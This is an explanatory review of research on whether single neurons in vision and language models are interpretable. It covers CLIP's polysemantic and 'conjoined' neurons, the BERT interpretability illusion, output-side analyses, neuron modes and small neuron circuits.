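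Researchers who look only at the images that activate a neuron most strongly can miss other things it responds to. For example, the strongest activations of a neuron for East Africa came from flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium activations, which are much more common, depended mostly on people's ethnicity.

Nick Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images for these studies without knowing the activations, but he knew what the team thought each neuron represented. A second labeller who didn't know this would have made the categories more trustworthy.

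### Nine neurons out of fifty

Researchers picked out most of the neurons above because they were striking. To estimate how typical these neurons are, Goh and colleagues also sorted 50 neurons sampled from the last convolutional layer.

| Judgement | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 38 | 76% |
| Polysemantic, but with interpretable facets | 9 | 18% |
| Not yet interpretable | 3 | 6% |

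They gave a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88% for the interpretable share, but none for the polysemantic share. The usual formula for the margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.18 and n = 50, the margin is about 11 percentage points, so the interval runs from 7% to 29%. The formula is rough for a count as low as nine. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small counts, gives 10% to 31%. In a layer of 2,560 neurons, that range corresponds to about 250 to 790 polysemantic neurons.

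Mu and Andreas judged 31% of their neurons polysemantic, at the very top of this range. The comparison doesn't show that CLIP has fewer mixed neurons than their scene network, because the samples were small and each team judged neurons by its own standard. A team that accepts a shared topic as a single meaning will call fewer neurons mixed.

Other evidence does suggest that single neurons in this layer carry a lot of information. Goh and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that used only about three neurons per class on average. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 56.4% of the images, which is remarkable for so few neurons, though poor by modern standards.

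*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports far less favourable results for neurons in another version of CLIP. It introduces a score for how similar the images that activate a neuron are to one another, giving more weight to images that activate it more strongly. When 71 people judged which of two sets of images was more focused, the score matched their judgement in 79% of cases. In every layer tested, the best original neuron scored only 0.01, while the best units from sparse autoencoders scored between 0.57 and 1.

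These figures don't contradict the 76%. They come from the residual stream of a vision transformer, which is the running total to which each layer adds its output. No ReLU acts on the individual numbers in that total, so there is less reason to expect each one to be meaningful. The score also uses another vision network to measure how similar images are, which could penalize a neuron for responding to both a face and a written name.

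### Conjoined neurons

Goh and colleagues noticed that the seemingly unrelated things a polysemantic neuron in CLIP responds to often have a connection that doesn't look like chance. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Another responds to actors and velociraptors.

These words are connected by their spelling. "Philadelphia", "Philippines" and "Philip" all begin with the same four letters, while "actor" and "velociraptor" both end in "tor". CLIP also has neurons that respond to fragments of words, such as one for "-ing" whose activation falls roughly with the number of letter edits needed to produce "-ing". A neuron that responded to anything resembling "actor" would respond quite strongly to "raptor", which is two edits away.

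But these neurons don't respond only to spelling. Goh and colleagues describe the concepts as "conjoined", meaning that they overlap superficially in one facet and spread out in several directions. For the Philadelphia neuron, that facet would be text. Photographs of Philadelphia and the Philippines needn't have anything visible in common.

Researchers had considered whether the cat and car neuron responded to a shared feature or to unrelated cases. A conjoined neuron falls between these two possibilities because it has a shared feature in one facet and separate concepts in the others.

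Everything the Philadelphia neuron responds to could also be described as things whose names begin with "Phil". That would be a strange abstraction, but if the description is right, the neuron should also respond to photographs of a philharmonic orchestra, or of a stamp collection without the word "philately" visible. If it doesn't, the neuron combines a few particular concepts whose names look alike.

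Goh and colleagues suggested three possible reasons for conjoined neurons. One is that the connection could be left over from early in training, before the network could tell the words apart. A neuron that responded to "Phil" would have been active for pictures of both places whenever their names appeared in them, for example on signs or postcards. Training could then have strengthened the neuron's connections to other things in those pictures. This idea resembles the recursive generalization that Cammarata, a co-author, proposed more fully in 2026, and researchers could test it in the same way using saved copies of the network.

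Alternatively, the words may still be hard for the network to tell apart in some situations. Goh and colleagues give very large type as an example. If so, "Philippines" and "Philadelphia" should produce different activations in small, clear lettering but nearly the same activation in huge lettering.

The third suggestion is that joining similar words helps pack many concepts into few neurons more efficiently, as in superposition. The article doesn't explain why it would. Plain compression requires that the inputs sharing a neuron rarely occur together, and similar spelling has no obvious bearing on that. If compression alone determined which concepts share a neuron, Philadelphia would be as likely to share one with velociraptors as with the Philippines. The spelling connections, if real, are therefore some evidence against compression as a complete explanation.

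Goh and colleagues warned that the connections between a neuron's concepts could be coincidences, because each concept has many facets and any two might overlap somewhere. For example, if two unrelated concepts each have ten closely associated words, there are 100 possible pairs of words. If each pair has a 1% chance of sharing a conspicuous run of letters, the chance of finding at least one such pair is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The article gives only a few examples and no count. To rule out coincidence, researchers could list the concepts for every mixed neuron, shuffle them between neurons, and see whether people find fewer connections in the shuffled pairs.

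Later research on language models makes the spelling explanation more plausible. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured how much neuron activations overlap between sentences. In all nine models they tested, the overlap was greater when two sentences used the same word with different meanings, such as "bank" for money and for a river, than when they used different words with the same meaning. When they applied standard measures of polysemanticity to their dataset, about 57% of the input pairs that made a neuron look polysemantic shared a word.

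That dataset consists of ambiguous words, so the 57% isn't an estimate for neurons in general. Ait Hou and Hwa also didn't test CLIP. A shared word could explain why the Philadelphia neuron responds to lettering, but not why it responds to photographs without any. Captions might explain the response to those photographs. If the text encoder produces partly similar numbers for "Philadelphia" and "Philippines", training rewards the image encoder for producing partly similar numbers for photographs of the two places.

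### What a neuron contributes to the output

All of these descriptions are based on what activates a neuron. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, instead studied what each neuron adds to CLIP's output. They presented the work in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The study covers versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer, which divides the picture into patches. The transformer's layers contain neurons, which process each patch separately, and attention heads, which move information between patches.

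A neuron can affect the output in several ways. Its direct contribution is nearly the same for every picture in these models. Ablation isn't very informative either, because many neurons carry similar information and others make up for the loss. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore calculated what they call the second-order effect, the part of a neuron's contribution that passes through later attention heads and from there straight to the output:

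effect = sum over later heads h and patches i of pᵢ · aₕᵢ · dₕ

Here pᵢ is the neuron's activation at patch i, and aₕᵢ is how much head h draws on that patch. Both depend on the picture. The last factor, dₕ, is a direction in the output that depends only on the network's weights.

Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of the images. The researchers showed this by replacing each neuron's effect with its average on all images except those where the effect was largest, which hardly changed the network's accuracy on ImageNet. The remaining images could still be varied, since 2% of ImageNet is enough to cover 20 whole categories.

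A neuron's effect was also close to a single direction, whose strength depended on the picture. Because CLIP's images and texts share one output space, Gandelsman and colleagues could describe that direction as a weighted sum of words from the 30,000 most common in English. The descriptions of many neurons included words for unrelated things, such as ships and cars. The top four words for neuron 2914 were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". With longer descriptions instead of single words, the top results included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the folds on a bullmastiff's neck.

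Gandelsman and colleagues present this neuron as polysemantic, but most of the list would fit a theme of wealth. Cirrus is also the name of a company that makes small private planes. The motorhome and the dog fit less well. If the neuron responds to luxury, champagne and jewellery should activate it more than a cargo ship or a rusty hatchback. If it responds to both ships and cars, champagne and jewellery should activate it less.

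Whatever the reason for the mixture, it affects CLIP's answers. Gandelsman and colleagues looked for words that shared neurons with a wrong answer, then used an image generator to add the things they named to a picture. When choosing between "dog" and "deer", CLIP misclassified an average of 22.7 out of 100 such pictures of dogs, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons. It misclassified 7 out of 100 pictures of ships as automobiles, compared with 1.3 for random neurons. These success rates are modest, but the method did better than the alternatives in all five tasks.

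Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, applied a similar analysis to the kind of network and layer that Goh and colleagues had studied, but found that one direction per neuron was not enough. Replacing each neuron's contribution with its main direction reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 70.7% to 66.9%, and even four directions per neuron gave only 70.0%. The output of this layer passes through attention heads, and a neuron can contribute something different through each one. When they treated every combination of a neuron and a head separately, one direction per combination restored accuracy to 70.7%.

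Some of these neuron-head combinations are narrower than the neuron. Neuron 624 responds to butterflies in general, but its contribution through head 21 is largest for clothing with butterflies on it. Anything that uses the network's output could in principle tell these apart, even though the neuron has only one activation at each position. But Bu and Gandelsman found that the combinations are still polysemantic, with unrelated pictures among those that produce the largest contributions.

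## Neurons in BERT whose meaning changed with the text (2021)

The Spider-Man neuron seemed to have one meaning because the inputs that activated it most strongly all concerned one subject. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that such evidence can mislead. They studied neurons whose strongest inputs had an obvious theme in one collection of sentences and a different, equally obvious theme in another.

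BERT is a language model from Google that turns text into lists of numbers called embeddings. It adds a marker to the start of each sentence, and its final layer produces 768 numbers for that marker, which can serve as a summary of the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each of the 768 positions as a neuron and the number in that position as its activation.

### One neuron, three readings

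They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT. For neuron 221, they reported the strongest sentences in three of them:

| Collection | Sentences | What the strongest sentences had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Quora Question Pairs (questions from a question-and-answer site) | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
| QNLI (passages from Wikipedia) | 58,645 | They begin with a date and report an event |
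| Toronto BookCorpus (sentences from novels) | 198,085 | A character takes out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie |

The fourth collection was a random sample of 203,736 sentences from Wikipedia. BERT was the same for every collection, but someone who had seen only the Quora questions would have called neuron 221 a neuron for song titles, and someone who had seen only QNLI would have called it a neuron for historical events.

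To find out how common this was, the researchers showed one another sets of ten sentences, each set from a single collection. A set contained the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, those that scored highest along a random direction, or sentences chosen at random. Two people checked each set for a pattern, knowing which collection it came from but not whether the sentences had been chosen at random. A pattern could be a topic, a phrase or a structure, such as equal length, and at least three of the ten sentences had to share it.

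| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Random directions | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The patterns were therefore mostly real. They were also stronger in the neurons' sets, covering an average of 6.8 sentences out of ten, compared with 5.1 in the random sets. But they changed from one collection to the next, and the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

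Random directions did as well as neurons, as Szegedy and colleagues had reported for image networks in 2013. With only 25 sets, the 80% for neurons has a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 91%, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. There is also less reason to expect these neurons to differ from random directions, because no function like the ReLU acts on each of the 768 numbers separately.

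### Slices and clusters

Bolukbasi and colleagues explained the illusion mainly by two facts about the embeddings. First, each collection covers a narrow range of language. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the four collections formed separate clumps, and a linear classifier identified which collection a sentence came from with high accuracy. Second, sentences on the same topic have similar embeddings, so they form clusters within each collection.

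A made-up example with two numbers per sentence shows how these facts combine. The neuron's activation is the first number.

| Cluster | Collection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about songs | Quora | (0.9, 0.8) |
| Questions about recipes | Quora | (0.3, 0.9) |
| Dated events | Wikipedia | (0.8, −0.7) |
| Descriptions of rivers | Wikipedia | (0.2, −0.5) |

On Quora, the sentences that activate the neuron most strongly are all about songs, and on Wikipedia they are all about dated events. Each description is correct for its own collection, but the two topics are far apart on the second number, and the neuron needn't represent either one. Each topic is the cluster that lies furthest along the neuron's direction in that collection's slice.

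The researchers distinguished three ways BERT might represent a concept. A global concept becomes more common as one moves in a certain direction from any starting point. A dataset-level concept does so only within the region that one dataset occupies. A local concept is a cluster, with no direction along which it becomes more common.

They looked for the first two by counting words. For each neuron, they divided a collection's sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. By chance, 1.7% of neuron-word pairs would show a steady trend. Within a single collection, between 23% and 30% did. Only 1.9% of pairs had a steady trend in all four collections, but if the trends were independent, chance would produce this in about one in 13 million pairs. So BERT has some global directions. The words with the most global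 directions were mostly very common, such as "can", "is" and "are", and few people would notice these in a list of ten sentences about songs.

To test whether the visible patterns came from clusters, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the similarities among a neuron's top ten sentences with the similarities between each of those sentences and its nearest neighbours in the full embedding. If the top ten come from one cluster, the two sets of similarities should overlap. The overlap was greater for the groups of ten in which people had found a pattern, with an average score of 0.026 compared with 0.010 for the others. As the researchers acknowledge, this test can't by itself distinguish a cluster from a global concept, but a global concept wouldn't have changed with the collection of sentences.

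Unusual sentences also contributed to the illusion. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest made up 48% of the entries in the neurons' top tens. One question, about a line in a Dr. Dre song, was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The next two most frequent were about songs and a television show, with the titles in quotation marks. This may partly explain why neuron 221 seemed to be about songs. But unusual sentences can't fully explain the illusion, which persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1%, and even the most distant 10%.

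Some patterns were probably imaginary. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6, and they disagreed about 38% of the random sets.

### A neuron that only looks pure

People found patterns in neuron 221's sentences far more reliably than in random ones, so noise doesn't explain the neuron well. An artefact of the method is a closer explanation, because the choice of text made a BERT neuron with no simple meaning look clean. Nguyen and colleagues had considered the opposite artefact for the turtle neuron, that faulty clustering had made a neuron with clean facets look mixed.

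If the neuron represented an abstraction, one description would have to cover questions about songs, dated events and people taking things out of their pockets. Bolukbasi and colleagues didn't find such a description. If the network were compressing concepts, it would store songs and dates in the same neuron, and later neurons would have to recover each of them. The researchers' own account doesn't require the neuron to store songs or dates. The two explanations can both be partly right, because the researchers thought many of the directions probably line up with several concepts at once.

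They differ in what should happen if someone raises neuron 221's activation for an arbitrary sentence, such as one about a river. If the neuron stores songs as a global concept, the sentence's new embedding should be closer to those of sentences about songs. If songs are only a cluster, the new embedding will usually be in a part of the space unrelated to songs.

This result makes any neuron's top examples weaker evidence of what it responds to. ImageNet also covers a narrow range of images, many of them of dogs, so a neuron whose top nine images are all dogs might have a different top nine in a collection of street scenes. Testing the neuron on a second collection is an easy check, and so is comparing it with random directions. Without that comparison, 80% of BERT's neurons would have looked like evidence that neurons can be interpreted one at a time.

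Pooling the collections wouldn't remove the problem. The ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between two collections. In the rest, the top ten sentences from one collection all activated the neuron more strongly than any from the other, so a pooled top ten would have hidden the second pattern. Some of the patterns therefore describe fairly weak responses, like the turtle neuron's responses to the trucks on its list of 1,000 images.

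### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap argue for returning to neurons, which they say researchers gave up on partly because of the BERT result. They avoid part of the problem by studying what a neuron contributes, which depends less on the choice of text than the neuron's top examples do.

The neurons in question are the hidden neurons inside a language model's layers, unlike the 768 output numbers in BERT. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a residual stream, or running total, for each one. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain, a hidden neuron can change this total in only one way:

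contribution = h · w

Here h is the neuron's activation, a single number that depends on the text, and w is a list of numbers fixed by the model's weights. Unrelated inputs can activate the neuron, but it always adds the same list w, multiplied by h.

They translate w into words with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced this tool for finding the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a later part of the network changes when each number in an earlier part changes slightly. The lens averages such tables over many positions in many texts. It therefore still depends somewhat on the text, and some positions add a lot of noise to the average, according to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*. They developed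 a version of the lens that discards much of this noise.

Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It responds to questions about a password cracker and to questions about a Gospel. Its activation is negative in both cases, so it adds −w, which the lens decodes as "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't include the name, so someone relying on that description would miss the connection.

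Their figure of about 1% or fewer counts only cases in which a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is a different test from the one researchers had applied to the cat and car neuron. Three examples, the last two invented, show the difference.

| Neuron | What activates it | What it adds | Unrelated inputs? | Two concepts at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The John neuron | Password crackers, the Gospels | "John" | Yes | No |
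| A cat and car neuron | Cats, cars | "cat" and "car" together, whichever it detects | Yes | Yes |
| A neuron with two signs | Ships (positive), baking (negative) | Words about ships, or words about baking | Yes | No |

Compression in its simplest form would produce neurons like the second one, which adds "car" even when the text is about cats, so other neurons have to cancel the mistake. If language models relied heavily on such neurons, the lens should have found two concepts in far more than 1% of cases, so the result is decent evidence against that kind of sharing.

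It says much less about neurons like the third, which has two unrelated functions but never performs both at once. The John neuron also barely counts as representing a single concept. The password cracker and the apostle share only a name, much as Philadelphia and the Philippines share four letters in the CLIP example. The neuron is pure only if "the word John" is an acceptable meaning. For predicting the next word it probably is, because the model has to produce the same token in both cases.

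The lens is also limited to describing contributions as concepts that the model could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model does far more automatic processing beneath these concepts. A neuron that tracks grammar or position in a sentence may contribute something that no list of words describes well. The 1% figure is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, so it doesn't measure how many neurons ever mix two concepts.

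Shone and Dunlap also tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This is the kind of distributed representation that Nguyen and colleagues suspected, except that its parts can be interpreted.

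In the second article, they chose neurons by both their inputs and outputs and used them to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If their descriptions had depended as much on one collection of text as neuron 221's did, the neurons would probably have been poor detectors.

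### Jobs and modes

Cammarata, who rejects superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's mixed neurons, has made a similar case for language models. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so the invented neuron for ships and baking would count as two poles with one main job each. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one main job in about 81% of neurons, but some of those neurons still do two unrelated things.

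The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on the cutoff used. When weak activations are counted, a neuron's responses include related subjects. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Its apparently unrelated responses often came just before the word "boat". The team's tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. In 2023, an earlier project that he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so the two figures don't show how much of the difference comes from cleaner neurons.

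Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, tried to define a neuron's "job" more precisely. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. For each strong activation of a neuron, they traced which earlier neurons had caused it and how it affected later neurons. Then they grouped activations with similar causes and effects into modes. *DUNE* sorts activations similarly, but by their causes alone.

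Two texts on different subjects belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A Colorado neuron, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also divides activations into modes, but by the meaning of the text, and describes polysemanticity in language models as widespread. The two views conflict less than they seem, because a neuron can respond to many subjects and still have one role.

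The modes mainly cover strong activations. To justify this, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations for each token, which raised the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, by only 2.9%. They also wrote a description of each neuron and tested it in several ways. Given the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, but it only had to distinguish such passages from random text. The description "questions about songs" would also separate neuron 221's top Quora sentences from random ones. In a better test, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. This would be unlikely to work if a description fitted only a quirk of the corpus.

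### Circuits made of neurons

A neuron can have a clear description and still be a poor unit for explaining how a model reaches an answer. Arora and colleagues tested this second question on subject–verb agreement, where Llama 3.1 8B has to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the top ones, and set the others to their average activation. They measured the result as

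faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

where m is how strongly the network prefers the right verb: with only the circuit intact, with nothing intact, or with the whole model intact. If the preference is 5 for the whole model, 0 with nothing intact and 4.5 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. They also removed the circuit alone, which should destroy the preference.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, matching the features of sparse autoencoders. Earlier comparisons had favoured the autoencoders partly because they used a layer's outputs instead of the activations of its hidden neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the outputs, the circuits had to be about 100 times larger. BERT's 768 numbers are also outputs, so we may learn little about BERT's hidden neurons from neuron 221.

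A neuron in a small circuit may still have more than one meaning, since it could help with verbs here and with something unrelated elsewhere. Agreement is also a simple task with templated sentences. A follow-up on more varied predictions, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), reports one case in which six neurons, together with four that are always on, largely preserved the prediction after the researchers removed all other hidden neurons in six layers. Many prompts remained unexplained, either because the model uses many neurons for them or because the search missed the right ones.

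### Are the texts too easy?

One objection to the new results rests on the same lesson as neuron 221. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Tigges and colleagues used and argues that explanations matter most in unfamiliar situations. The post proposes harder material: patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, odd tokens that make models misbehave, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safety training. If a neuron for Colorado does something else in gibberish, a description based on ordinary text won't reveal it. The post reports no experiments, so it gives a reason to test the descriptions on such texts but no evidence that they would fail.

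inneratom-ai tested how far the sparsity result extends, using 23 open models. Allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron has a short description, nobody can read 286,000 of them to explain one word.

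The same study found something close to the BERT illusion inside two mixture-of-experts models. Neurons in the experts looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. Unlike the text collections in the BERT experiment, though, the router's groupings are part of the model, and an expert's neurons process only the tokens they are sent. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. The group also plans a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.
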